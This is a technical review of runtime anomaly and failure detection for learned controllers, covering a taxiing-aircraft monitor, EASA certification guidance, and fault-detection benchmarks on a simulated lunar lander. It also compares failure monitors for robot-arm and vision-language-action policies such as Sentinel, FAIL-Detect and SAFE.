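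A safe fallback also has to exist. The paper counts only leaving the runway as unsafe, so a stationary aircraft is safe by definition, even though it would be a serious hazard to another aircraft about to land there. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the run. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues) later added a language model's judgement of anomalies to this kind of safe control.

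### What European guidance asks of monitoring

Regulators have a practical interest in automatic taxiing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a Boeing taxiing system among the worked examples in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA published this issue in March 2024 as a first set of objectives for companies seeking approval, and states that it is not yet definitive guidance. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

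In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation.

According to certification guidance summarised by Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, a system must monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution. The permitted conditions form its operational design domain, which might restrict flights to between 10 am and 2 pm. Setting the limits of this domain is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes processes for specifying it.

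In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that a regulator could ask an applicant how it will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" after deployment. The regulator could also ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal conditions.

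Unlike the monitor of Sinha and colleagues, a monitor of the operational design domain would stop the taxiing aircraft in any rain if the domain included only clear mornings, even if the network handled the rain well. It would also miss a fault on a clear morning. But engineers can define a domain without collecting examples of failures, and a domain monitor could check whether current conditions resemble those of the calibration runs, which the calibrated guarantee requires. In fog, it could stop the aircraft because no calibration run had included fog.

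## Faults in a simulated lunar lander controlled by reinforcement learning

The monitor on the taxiing aircraft scores camera images, so it would probably miss a fault that shows only in how the aircraft responds to commands, such as a weak brake. Researchers have mostly studied how to detect such faults in small simulated tasks, with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each step it receives the current state, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well. Training changes the policy so that it collects more total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Unlike imitation learning, this doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right actions. But the policy learns only from the physics and sensors of its training environment, and either may change later.

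### One lander and nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight anomaly detectors on LunarLander, a standard task in which a small craft has to land gently on a pad. The state is eight numbers that give the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the policy fires the main, left or right engine, or none. All the flights used the same trained policy, which had mastered the task.

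Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to 30 ordinary flights of up to 500 steps and then tested it on 20 faulty flights for each fault. The faults began at step 166 and lasted until the end. Five of them affect the sensor readings:

- **Noise** adds a random error to every reading.
- **Dropout** replaces random readings with zero.
- **Shuffling** rearranges some readings in time, so that they keep their usual range but no longer match the others.
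- **Shift** gives all the readings a different average and a wider spread.
- **Delay** replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier.

The other four affect the craft itself:

- **Stuck actuator** makes the engines repeat an earlier action instead of the commanded one.
- **Scaled dynamics** multiplies every change in the state by a constant, as a different mass or engine strength might.
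- **Main-engine fault** applies the same scaling, but only when the policy commands the main engine.
- **Gradual drift** increases the scaling slowly over 200 steps.

Mittag and colleagues added the sensor faults to recordings of ordinary flights, so every detector scores the same flight and only the readings differ from the original. They ran the four faults in the craft itself live in the simulator, where each altered state affects the policy's next action, because editing a recording would not work for these faults. If the log were changed to show the main engine stuck on, the recorded craft would still fall as though the engine were off, and the policy's later commands would not respond to the extra thrust. For the stuck actuator, the detectors receive the action that the policy commanded, not the one the engines carried out, since an ordinary log would not show the difference.

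Working from recordings also makes the sensor faults less realistic. The policy flew the lander using correct readings, and only the detectors received the faulty ones. In use, the policy would act on the faulty readings too, which would change the flight.

### Three kinds of anomaly score

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state x lies from the average ordinary state μ:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

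The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose two readings each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Without the correction, the state (2, 2) scores about 4 and the state (2, −2) scores 80. Each reading is equally unusual in both states, but the second state scores higher because the two readings nearly always rise and fall together in ordinary flights.

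This score uses one state at a time. The other two scores need a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Ensemble disagreement uses M such models, each trained on a different random sample of the ordinary data, and measures how much their predictions vary:

z = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where ŝₘ is the prediction of model m and s̄ is the average prediction.

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) also has several models, but each predicts a probability distribution instead of a single state. PEDM draws random samples from every distribution and compares them with s′, the state that actually follows. Its score is the smallest squared error:

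z = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝₘₖ‖²,

where ŝₘₖ is the k-th sample from model m.

The two scores can differ greatly for the same event. Suppose every model predicts that the craft's height will be 9.8 after the next step, but a fault takes it to 9.5. The disagreement is zero because the models all predict the same height, and the fault does not change their predictions. PEDM's score is about 0.3² = 0.09, which may be high for a craft that normally moves predictably.

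Using the smallest error helps when more than one outcome is possible. If a leg might touch the ground on the next step, some samples will include contact and others will not, so one of them is likely to be close to the true outcome. But the result of a mild fault can also be close to one of the samples, which makes the fault harder to detect.

### Which faults the detectors found

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874. A detector that scores time-series features, such as the averages and spreads of recent readings, came second with 0.839. Kernel density estimation, which scores how rare similar states were in ordinary flights, reached 0.730. Ensemble disagreement reached 0.720 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.649.

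CUSUM, which kept false alarms low for the emergency brake, scored 0.495, no better than guessing. This version adds up deviations from a fixed average. A lander's height and speed change during every flight, so the total probably grows on ordinary flights too.

The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. For FPR95, anomalies are the positive class. Mittag and colleagues measured the delay with a different threshold, which they set from ordinary flights. The delay cannot exceed 334 steps, because the flight ends then.

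| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Shuffling | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Shift | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
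| Main-engine fault | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

Four of the five sensor faults were almost trivial to detect. The stuck actuator was also fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary flight. The best detector for it responded to the unusual states that the craft soon reached and did not use information about actions, so an engineer could not tell from its alarm which part had failed.

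PEDM's long delays come mostly from its threshold, which was the highest score on a held-out set of ordinary flights, while the other detectors used a high percentile. On the scaled-dynamics fault, PEDM ranked faulty steps above ordinary ones very well, but its scores rarely passed the threshold until late in the flight. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC on this fault, 0.899, but raised its alarm sooner, after 27 steps on average, so choosing by AUROC alone would favor the slower detector.

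Detection also depends very much on how severe the fault is. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 is for a fault that makes every change in the state 2.2 times as large as normal. When the changes were only 1.15 times as large, its AUROC fell to 0.608.

The low score for the main-engine fault may partly reflect the benchmark's labels, which mark every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the main engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that recognised each of those steps perfectly and scored the rest as ordinary would have an AUROC of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, close to PEDM's result. This is not a strict limit, because the live fault also changes the later flight, but a score near 0.6 does not necessarily mean that the detector failed whenever the engine fired.

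### Why a late reading looks ordinary

A density method checks whether the current state resembles states from ordinary flights. If the readings arrive five steps late, each one is still a true state from an ordinary flight, with a height, speed and tilt that fit together. The method therefore has nothing to detect, however long the delay lasts.

A dynamics model gets only slightly more evidence of the delay. Two consecutive late readings also record a real move from one state to the next. Only the action is wrong, because the policy chose it five steps after the first of the two states. PEDM can detect the delay only when that action differs from the one taken at the first state, since otherwise the transition looks normal. This probably explains why it beat the other detectors but scored only 0.697.

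Delayed readings are dangerous for a controller because a craft that is descending quickly may start to brake too late if it reacts to its height from a few steps ago, even though every number it receives is plausible. Engineers can detect many delays more directly by timestamping each reading, but this fails if the sensor's clock is wrong or the sensor puts a new timestamp on old data.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

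Many earlier tests compared the scores after a fault began with the scores before it in the same flight. This is misleading if the scores also change during ordinary flights. An extreme example is a useless detector whose score is the step number. Every score after step 166 is higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

Matched-time evaluation removes this advantage. Mittag and colleagues pair each faulty flight with an ordinary one that starts from the same random seed, and compare the two flights' scores at the same steps. The useless detector now gives both flights the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

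The correction affected Lyapunov divergence most. This detector measures how quickly similar flights move apart, and its average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of fault-free flights as faulty, and Lyapunov divergence still separated it from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.812.

Two flights compared at the same time step can differ in other ways. After a live fault, the craft may still be hovering at step 300 when its ordinary twin has already landed. The score then reflects the fault's later effects as well as the fault itself, as Mittag and colleagues intend. The method can only be used to test detectors, because a craft in use has no ordinary twin for comparison.

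### From one policy to sixty

The OOD-RL-Bench results come from one policy in one environment, with exact numbers as inputs instead of camera images. The detectors scored the flights after they ended, so the experiment does not show whether an alarm would have saved the lander.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (November 2026) tested whether the findings hold more widely in a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They used six environments, including a simulated humanoid and a simple version of the video game Breakout, trained ten policies for each, and compared fifteen detectors. Before running any detector, they checked whether they could reliably control the strength of each fault. Only noise, dropout, shift and the stuck actuator passed in all six environments.

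The follow-up's new detector has two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. A transition's score depends on how far the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods is from its usual value. The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and scored a transition in less than a hundredth of the time PEDM took. But a version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

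Much of the improvement came from two steps in processing the scores. Comparing each score with its usual value at that step of an ordinary episode cut the average delay by 16 steps. Averaging the result over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium strength, but added four steps of delay. The comparison suits a task that always unfolds in roughly the same way, such as a landing. It would be harder to apply to driving, because the thirtieth second of one trip has little in common with that of another.

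The follow-up also shows that results from a single policy can be misleading. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time comparison, giving the detector the action as well as the state seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and matched times, the gain was 0.01. The policies nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the action added little information.

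Three of the four faults included in the higher averages are sensor faults that were almost trivial to detect on the lander, so the averages do not mean that the hard faults are now easy to detect. Delayed readings passed the check in only two environments, and the new detector's AUROC for them was about 0.68 in both. On the lander, the Mahalanobis distance and kernel density both scored about 0.51, which is consistent with the argument about plausible readings.

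In the follow-up, PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps because its threshold, like most of the others, was set at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores. Such a threshold flags about 25 steps in an ordinary 500-step flight. Even a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm about 20 steps after a fault, so PEDM's short delay is less impressive than it seems.

### Noise that lasts

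PEDM is one of a line of detectors that use prediction errors. Researchers have also applied this approach to inputs altered by an attacker. Danesh and Fern trained a network with a memory of earlier readings to predict several future ones in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). They tested it on sensor faults and on changes to the dynamics, such as wind or different gravity. Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM in 2023 and found that it matched the earlier network on those tests and beat it on most new tests.

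Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the noise in such tests was independent from one step to the next. Real errors often persist, as when dust on a lens distorts every picture in a similar way. In their experiments the readings were noisy from the start, and the anomaly was that the noise became correlated from one step to the next without becoming stronger.

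PEDM did little better than guessing. Its AUROC was about 0.5 when the readings were only noise, and averaged 0.59 when the noise was added to the readings of three control tasks. A model trained on independent noise predicts the same range for the next value, whatever the last value was. Correlated noise of the same strength stays within that range, so the prediction errors do not grow, and the correlation can be seen only over several readings.

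DEXTER, the detector proposed by Nasvytis and colleagues, therefore uses the last ten readings together. It computes hundreds of statistics for each part of the state, including averages, peaks and correlations over time. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by repeatedly splitting the data at random values and giving a high score to a point that ends up alone after few splits. On pure noise, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 when each value depended on the previous one, and 0.83 when each value depended on the one two steps back.

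However, PEDM was better at detecting severe faults in a pole-balancing task, such as a strong push or a large error in the actions. It scored between 0.90 and 1.0, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. DEXTER was better on minor versions of the same faults in four cases out of five. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

Their objection also applies to OOD-RL-Bench, whose noise is independent from step to step, so the near-perfect AUROC for noise on the lander may not hold for a sensor with a lasting error.

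Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, showed that a detector can do much of DEXTER's work with two statistics per window instead of 794. One is the average of the readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading x is to the earlier readings xᵢ:

k = c × exp(−Σᵢ (x − xᵢ)² / σ²),

where c and σ are settings. DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. On severe faults in a simulated robot arm, PEDM was still far ahead in four cases out of five.

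Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two statistics that ignore the order of the earlier readings can detect correlation over time. A likely reason is that correlated errors cancel out much less in an average than independent ones do. If single errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.32. This rises to about 0.92 if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95. Correlated noise therefore makes the window's average vary almost three times as much, although the individual readings are no noisier.

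### A guarantee on the detection rate

None of these detectors is guaranteed to catch a given share of anomalies. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) state in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that their detector is guaranteed to catch a chosen share, 1 − δ, of anomalous transitions. It should react both to states that were rare in training and to changes in the environment's dynamics.

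The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one reconstructs the new state given the previous state, with a large error if that transition was rare in training. The detector raises an alarm only if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold derived from errors recorded in the training environment.

Calibrating on ordinary data limits only false alarms. To guarantee detection, one must also assume that the autoencoders reconstruct anomalies at least as badly as ordinary transitions, and a fault such as delayed readings might well violate that assumption.

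Even with that assumption, the guarantee can bring many false positives. For δ = 5%, the rule puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of the ordinary errors, so a single autoencoder would flag at least 95% of anomalies but also about 95% of ordinary transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and use five autoencoders to reduce the false positive rate. But requiring all five to agree can also reduce detection. If each autoencoder misses a different 5% of the anomalies, the five together catch only 75%.

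Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for the taxiing aircraft needs no assumption about how anomalies will score, because their calibration runs contained faults.

The five autoencoders ranked transitions with an AUROC of 0.762 on a lander with altered gravity, wind or actions, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM. This result does not test the guarantee.

### Scoring the decisions instead of the inputs

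All of these detectors check whether the readings or the craft's movements are unusual. They can miss a lander that flies badly even though its sensors and engines work. If a worse policy takes over, each engine still has its normal effect, so PEDM's predictions may remain accurate until the craft reaches unfamiliar states.

Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, score the agent's decisions. They train a network to imitate recordings of normal behaviour, without access to rewards or a simulator. The network gives every available action a value, and from these values the method computes two features over a sliding window:

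- **Action optimality** measures how far the values of the chosen actions fall below those of the best available ones.
- **Sequential association** measures whether the estimated value of the state keeps rising, as it should when an agent approaches its goal.

An isolation forest then flags unusual combinations of the two.

On the lander, OIL-AD recognised flights by inferior policies, which collected an average reward of 57 instead of 281, with an F1 score of 99.8%. This score combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It reached 98.0% when Wang and colleagues added noise to the recorded states, presumably because the recorded actions no longer suited the altered states. The researchers tuned all the methods for the best F1 score, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

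The results were much weaker on real journeys. The F1 score was 80.4% for taxis in Chengdu with artificial detours and 39.6% for ships off the Australian coast. About seven in ten of the ship alarms were false. Every lander has the same goal, but ships travel to many ports, so a detour on the way to one port can look like a sensible route to another. A monitor that scores decisions needs information about the agent's goal, whereas PEDM needs only a model of how the vehicle normally responds to commands.

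## Robot arms that must notice they are failing

A robot arm usually has an explicit goal, such as folding a towel. But there are many right ways to fold a towel, and the policies researchers now use learn several of them from human demonstrations. A monitor therefore has to distinguish an unusual but sound movement from the start of a failure.

### Why varied actions are not a sign of failure

Most of these policies are generative, so they draw each output at random from a learned distribution. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible movement remains, so it can produce different movements from the same camera image. Each output is a chunk of several actions, and successive chunks usually overlap. If a chunk has 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the policy replans, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover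 the same moments as the first eight of the new one.

Suppose a box stands between the gripper and a cup, and the human demonstrators reached around it half the time on each side. A good policy will propose paths 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right. The variance of these proposals is 100 cm², although all of them are safe, and their average leads straight into the box. A policy that keeps closing the gripper on empty air may have almost no variance. A monitor that treats variance as uncertainty would flag the good policy and miss the failing one.

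Changes of plan are more informative. If the policy proposes the left path, then the right a moment later, then the left again, the arm may hit the box even though each proposal was sound.

### Sentinel and changes of plan

Agia, Sinha and colleagues published a monitor called Sentinel in 2024, and Agia's Stanford thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes it in full. Its first component, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. Each time the policy replans, STAC draws a batch of chunks and compares them with the previous batch where the two overlap. It adds up the differences over the run:

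ηₜ = Σᵢ D(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁).

Here πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ are the policy's distributions over the same future actions at two successive steps, and D is a statistical distance between them. If half of the samples go left at both steps, D is near zero, even though the samples differ from one another. If nearly all go left at one step and nearly all go right at the next, D is large. Because η is a sum, it also rises when the distribution changes slightly throughout a run.

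STAC needs no failed runs. It raises an alarm when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for a real-world task.

A robot that stands still acts consistently, so STAC misses the failure. Sentinel's second component covers this case by asking a vision-language model whether the robot is failing. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one. The video was essential, because GPT-4o flagged every successful run as a failure when it received only a single image.

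In a simulated task where two mobile robots had to close a box, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41% when Agia and colleagues changed the box's size and proportions. Across both conditions, STAC caught 99% of the erratic failures and wrongly flagged 6% of the successes. It raised the alarm after an average of 7.2 seconds with ordinary boxes and 14.7 seconds with altered ones. In other tests, where the robots mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, while the two components together caught 93%.

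The real task was to push a chair into place with a mobile robot. The test had ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

These sample sizes are small. A monitor that catches only 75% of failures would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. Ten calibration runs are also too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, because the usual conformal rule requires at least 19.

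### FAIL-Detect and a threshold that changes over time

STAC is slow to detect failures because its threshold requires a failing run to build up more inconsistency than nearly all successful runs do from start to finish. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested STAC in simulation without the vision-language model. In nearly all cases, its alarm came after the average successful run would have ended.

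Their own method, FAIL-Detect, also learns only from successful runs, but its threshold changes during the task. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, and the most consistent was one they call logpZO. It uses a network f that learns to turn observations (image features and the robot's joint and gripper readings) into random noise. Training takes an observation O and random noise Z, picks a point O + s(Z − O) on the line between them, with s between 0 and 1, and teaches f to output Z − O there. The score of a new observation is

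‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

Xu and colleagues expect O + f(O, 0) to look like ordinary noise for a familiar observation and to be larger for an unfamiliar one. The score can also be read more simply as a measure of how badly the network reproduces the observation, like an autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the noise in training averages zero and does not depend on O, the best output at s = 0 is −O, which makes the score zero. For a familiar observation (3, 1), the network outputs something close to (−3, −1). For an unfamiliar observation (7, −2), it might output (−5, 1), which gives a score of 2² + (−1)² = 5.

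To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues split the successful calibration runs into two groups. They use the first to compute the average score at each moment and, for most tasks, how much scores normally vary then. They use the second to choose how far above the average to set the threshold so that 95% of successful runs stay below it from beginning to end. Suppose the score is normally 10 ± 1 while the arm moves freely and 40 ± 5 while it grasps an object, and the calibration gives a margin of three times the normal variation. The threshold is then 13 during free movement and 55 during the grasp. A constant threshold of 55 would miss an abnormal score of 30 during free movement.

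Giving STAC a threshold of this kind cut its average detection time from 352 steps to 119 on a task in which a simulated arm places a square nut on a peg. Successful runs took 151 steps on average.

The simulated tests covered four tasks, some with one arm and some with two, and in half of them the camera moved up by 10 cm during the run. On real hardware, two Franka arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because they take the best of several scores in each test. In most cases, alarms came before the average successful run would have ended. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC took 1.45 seconds because it draws 256 chunks, so Xu and colleagues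 left it out of the hardware tests.

Thresholds set on ordinary runs worked when the camera moved in simulation, but they often failed on the real robots. When the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, the policy still succeeded in 58% of runs, but at worst the monitors flagged nearly all of those successes. Calibrating on successful runs from the new condition helped, but this requires the robot to have already succeeded several times in that condition.

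### SAFE and the internal features of a general policy

Sentinel and FAIL-Detect monitor policies trained on a single task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and a written instruction and can attempt tasks it wasn't trained on. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) put typical success rates for these models at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. They argue that a monitor for such a model can't treat every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because the model is meant to attempt unfamiliar tasks.

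SAFE uses the features from the VLA model's last layer, just before the model converts them into actions. In simulation these features often looked similar in failed runs from different tasks. A small network g turns the features e at each step into one number, and a sigmoid function σ brings this number between 0 and 1. One version of SAFE, SAFE-MLP, adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

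Training pushes this total up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so Gu and colleagues need to know only whether each run failed, not when. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, replaces the sum with a network that has a memory of earlier steps. Both versions use a time-varying threshold like FAIL-Detect's, calibrated on successful runs of the known tasks.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on several VLA models in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The tests on the Franka arm covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained the monitor on only some of the tasks to see whether it would recognise failures in the others.

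LIBERO, one of their simulated benchmarks, stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A monitor could therefore separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly just by counting seconds. To keep this from distorting their main comparison, they cut all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run.

| Score | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
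|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to nearest stored runs | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| STAC with one sample | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The figures are AUROCs. Gu and colleagues used failed runs as well as successful ones for both the distance score and logpZO, and scored how much closer the features were to failures than to successes, so neither method is a pure novelty detector here. On the real arm, where the tasks were more varied, failed runs no longer clustered in one region of the feature space, and no method was close to reliable on new tasks.

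SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, it often raised the alarm before a person watching the video would have intervened. With one VLA model on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after just the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake.

The bound on false alarms was less reliable on new tasks, as expected when the calibration runs come from other tasks. In three of five test settings, SAFE flagged more successful runs than the chosen rate allowed.

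### Monitors from 2026

Drawing many chunks at every step is too slow for most VLA models, so newer monitors compare the single chunk the policy just produced with the one before it. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the two chunks and the overall size of the new chunk, which tends to grow when the robot makes large corrections. A small network trained on successful and failed runs combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and the task description. The method works without access to the policy's internal features.

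Agia and colleagues found that a simple distance between chunks worked poorly on a task with several good solutions, but Huang and colleagues found it more informative than drawing extra samples. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) suggest that the simple distance can be more informative because a partly executed chunk has already committed the robot to one path, which the next chunk should continue. STAC also compares the alternatives the robot did not take, and these can disappear for good reasons once the robot has chosen.

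VLA-FAIL uses no failed runs. It raises an alarm if either of two scores passes its threshold. The first score is the disagreement between action chunks, divided by the robot's speed because a 1 cm change matters more in a slow, precise movement. This score is a moving average that gives each new value a weight of only 10%, so a single change of plan does not cause an alarm. The second score is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA model's last-layer features and those from its training data.

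On six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, the two scores caught different failures. Disagreement between chunks was better at detecting jerky movements, and the distance was better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. But an alarm that combines the scores also includes false alarms from the weaker one. With the VLA model π0.5 in a kitchen task, disagreement alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the combination had 0.74. Seligmann and colleagues say the method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does.

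SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even a good grasp made before the robot dropped the object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run by some margin. Training also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. The monitor thus learns roughly when the run went wrong without anyone labelling the moment. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best earlier classifier, and it was 13.1% more accurate and more than 2,000 times faster than a vision-language model.

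All these scores depend on what has happened so far or on the policy's current output. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also estimate what the next chunk will do. They train a detector on successful and failed runs to recognise failure in camera images. A second network predicts how the detector's internal summary of the image will change if the robot carries out the proposed chunk, and the detector scores the predicted summary. This could stop an arm before it knocks over a cup, while the current image still looks normal.

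In simulation with the VLA model OpenVLA, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 77% and SAFE-MLP 69%. On average, ReAP raised its alarm 33% of the way through the run and SAFE-MLP 64%, counting a missed failure as 100%. With another VLA model, π0, the two were almost equal in accuracy and timing, and RND, a score that measures only unfamiliarity, was as accurate as either, at 87%.

These studies agree that a policy's features and actions contain useful evidence of failure, and that different kinds of scores can catch different failures. They disagree on which score is best, partly because that depends on the policy. In Seligmann and colleagues' simulated tests, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 1.00 with one VLA model and 0.45 with another. Montoya and colleagues found the same kind of dependence with object detectors.

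Results on new tasks remain much weaker. ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks using only the first quarter of each simulated run, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP. Huang and colleagues then moved the monitors from simulation to a real humanoid robot with two new picking tasks. ActProbe correctly classified 11 of 24 runs, SAFE-MLP five and single-sample STAC one, while random guessing would get about 12. This was a hard test because the robot and tasks were new and the monitors had moved out of simulation, but it is close to what a customer with a new robot would face.

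### Should a monitor detect novelty or failure?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should find a model's errors, and that unfamiliar inputs are only a stand-in for them. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it handles correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer. A good monitor rejects everything outside this set and nothing inside it, whether or not an input resembles the training data. The two targets can differ in both directions. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of small test photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the bright photographs would discard four correct answers for every wrong one, and one that accepted all the ordinary photographs would pass the 6% that the classifier got wrong.

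They also tested what a perfect novelty detector could achieve, by simulating a monitor that always knew which images were unfamiliar. The tests combined two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the monitor missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the classifier also erred on ordinary images. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. Later work on monitoring has adopted their target, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which calls novelty detection "at best, a rough proxy" for finding errors.

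The usual argument against training a classifier on failures is that nobody can list every kind of failure in advance, so the classifier may miss those it was not trained on. Xu and colleagues point out that one policy for the nut-and-peg task failed in many ways. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg in several directions, or never left the table. Seligmann and colleagues add that collecting failures is costly and can be dangerous.

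The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Guérin and colleagues address how to evaluate monitors, and their experiments assume that the monitor has seen no examples of failure. The robot studies above already judge monitors by the failures they catch, even when the monitors are trained only on successes. For robot arms, the remaining disagreement is whether to train monitors on failures too.

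The robot results support Guérin and colleagues' warning about novelty. In the box-closing task, three monitors measured how far image features lay from those of successful runs. When the boxes were altered, the monitors flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded. FAIL-Detect had a similar problem with the crumpled towel, although Xu and colleagues note that many of the successes it flagged were slow or jerky and may have warranted an alarm.

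The robots also failed under ordinary conditions, for example in one run in ten on the nut-and-peg task. Novelty scores can still detect many of these failures because a robot acts in a closed loop. When the nut slips from the gripper, the arm is in a situation that appears in no successful demonstration, and in Xu and colleagues' example the score rose at that moment. Novelty is therefore a better sign of failure for a robot than for an image classifier, but the alarm may come only after the mistake.

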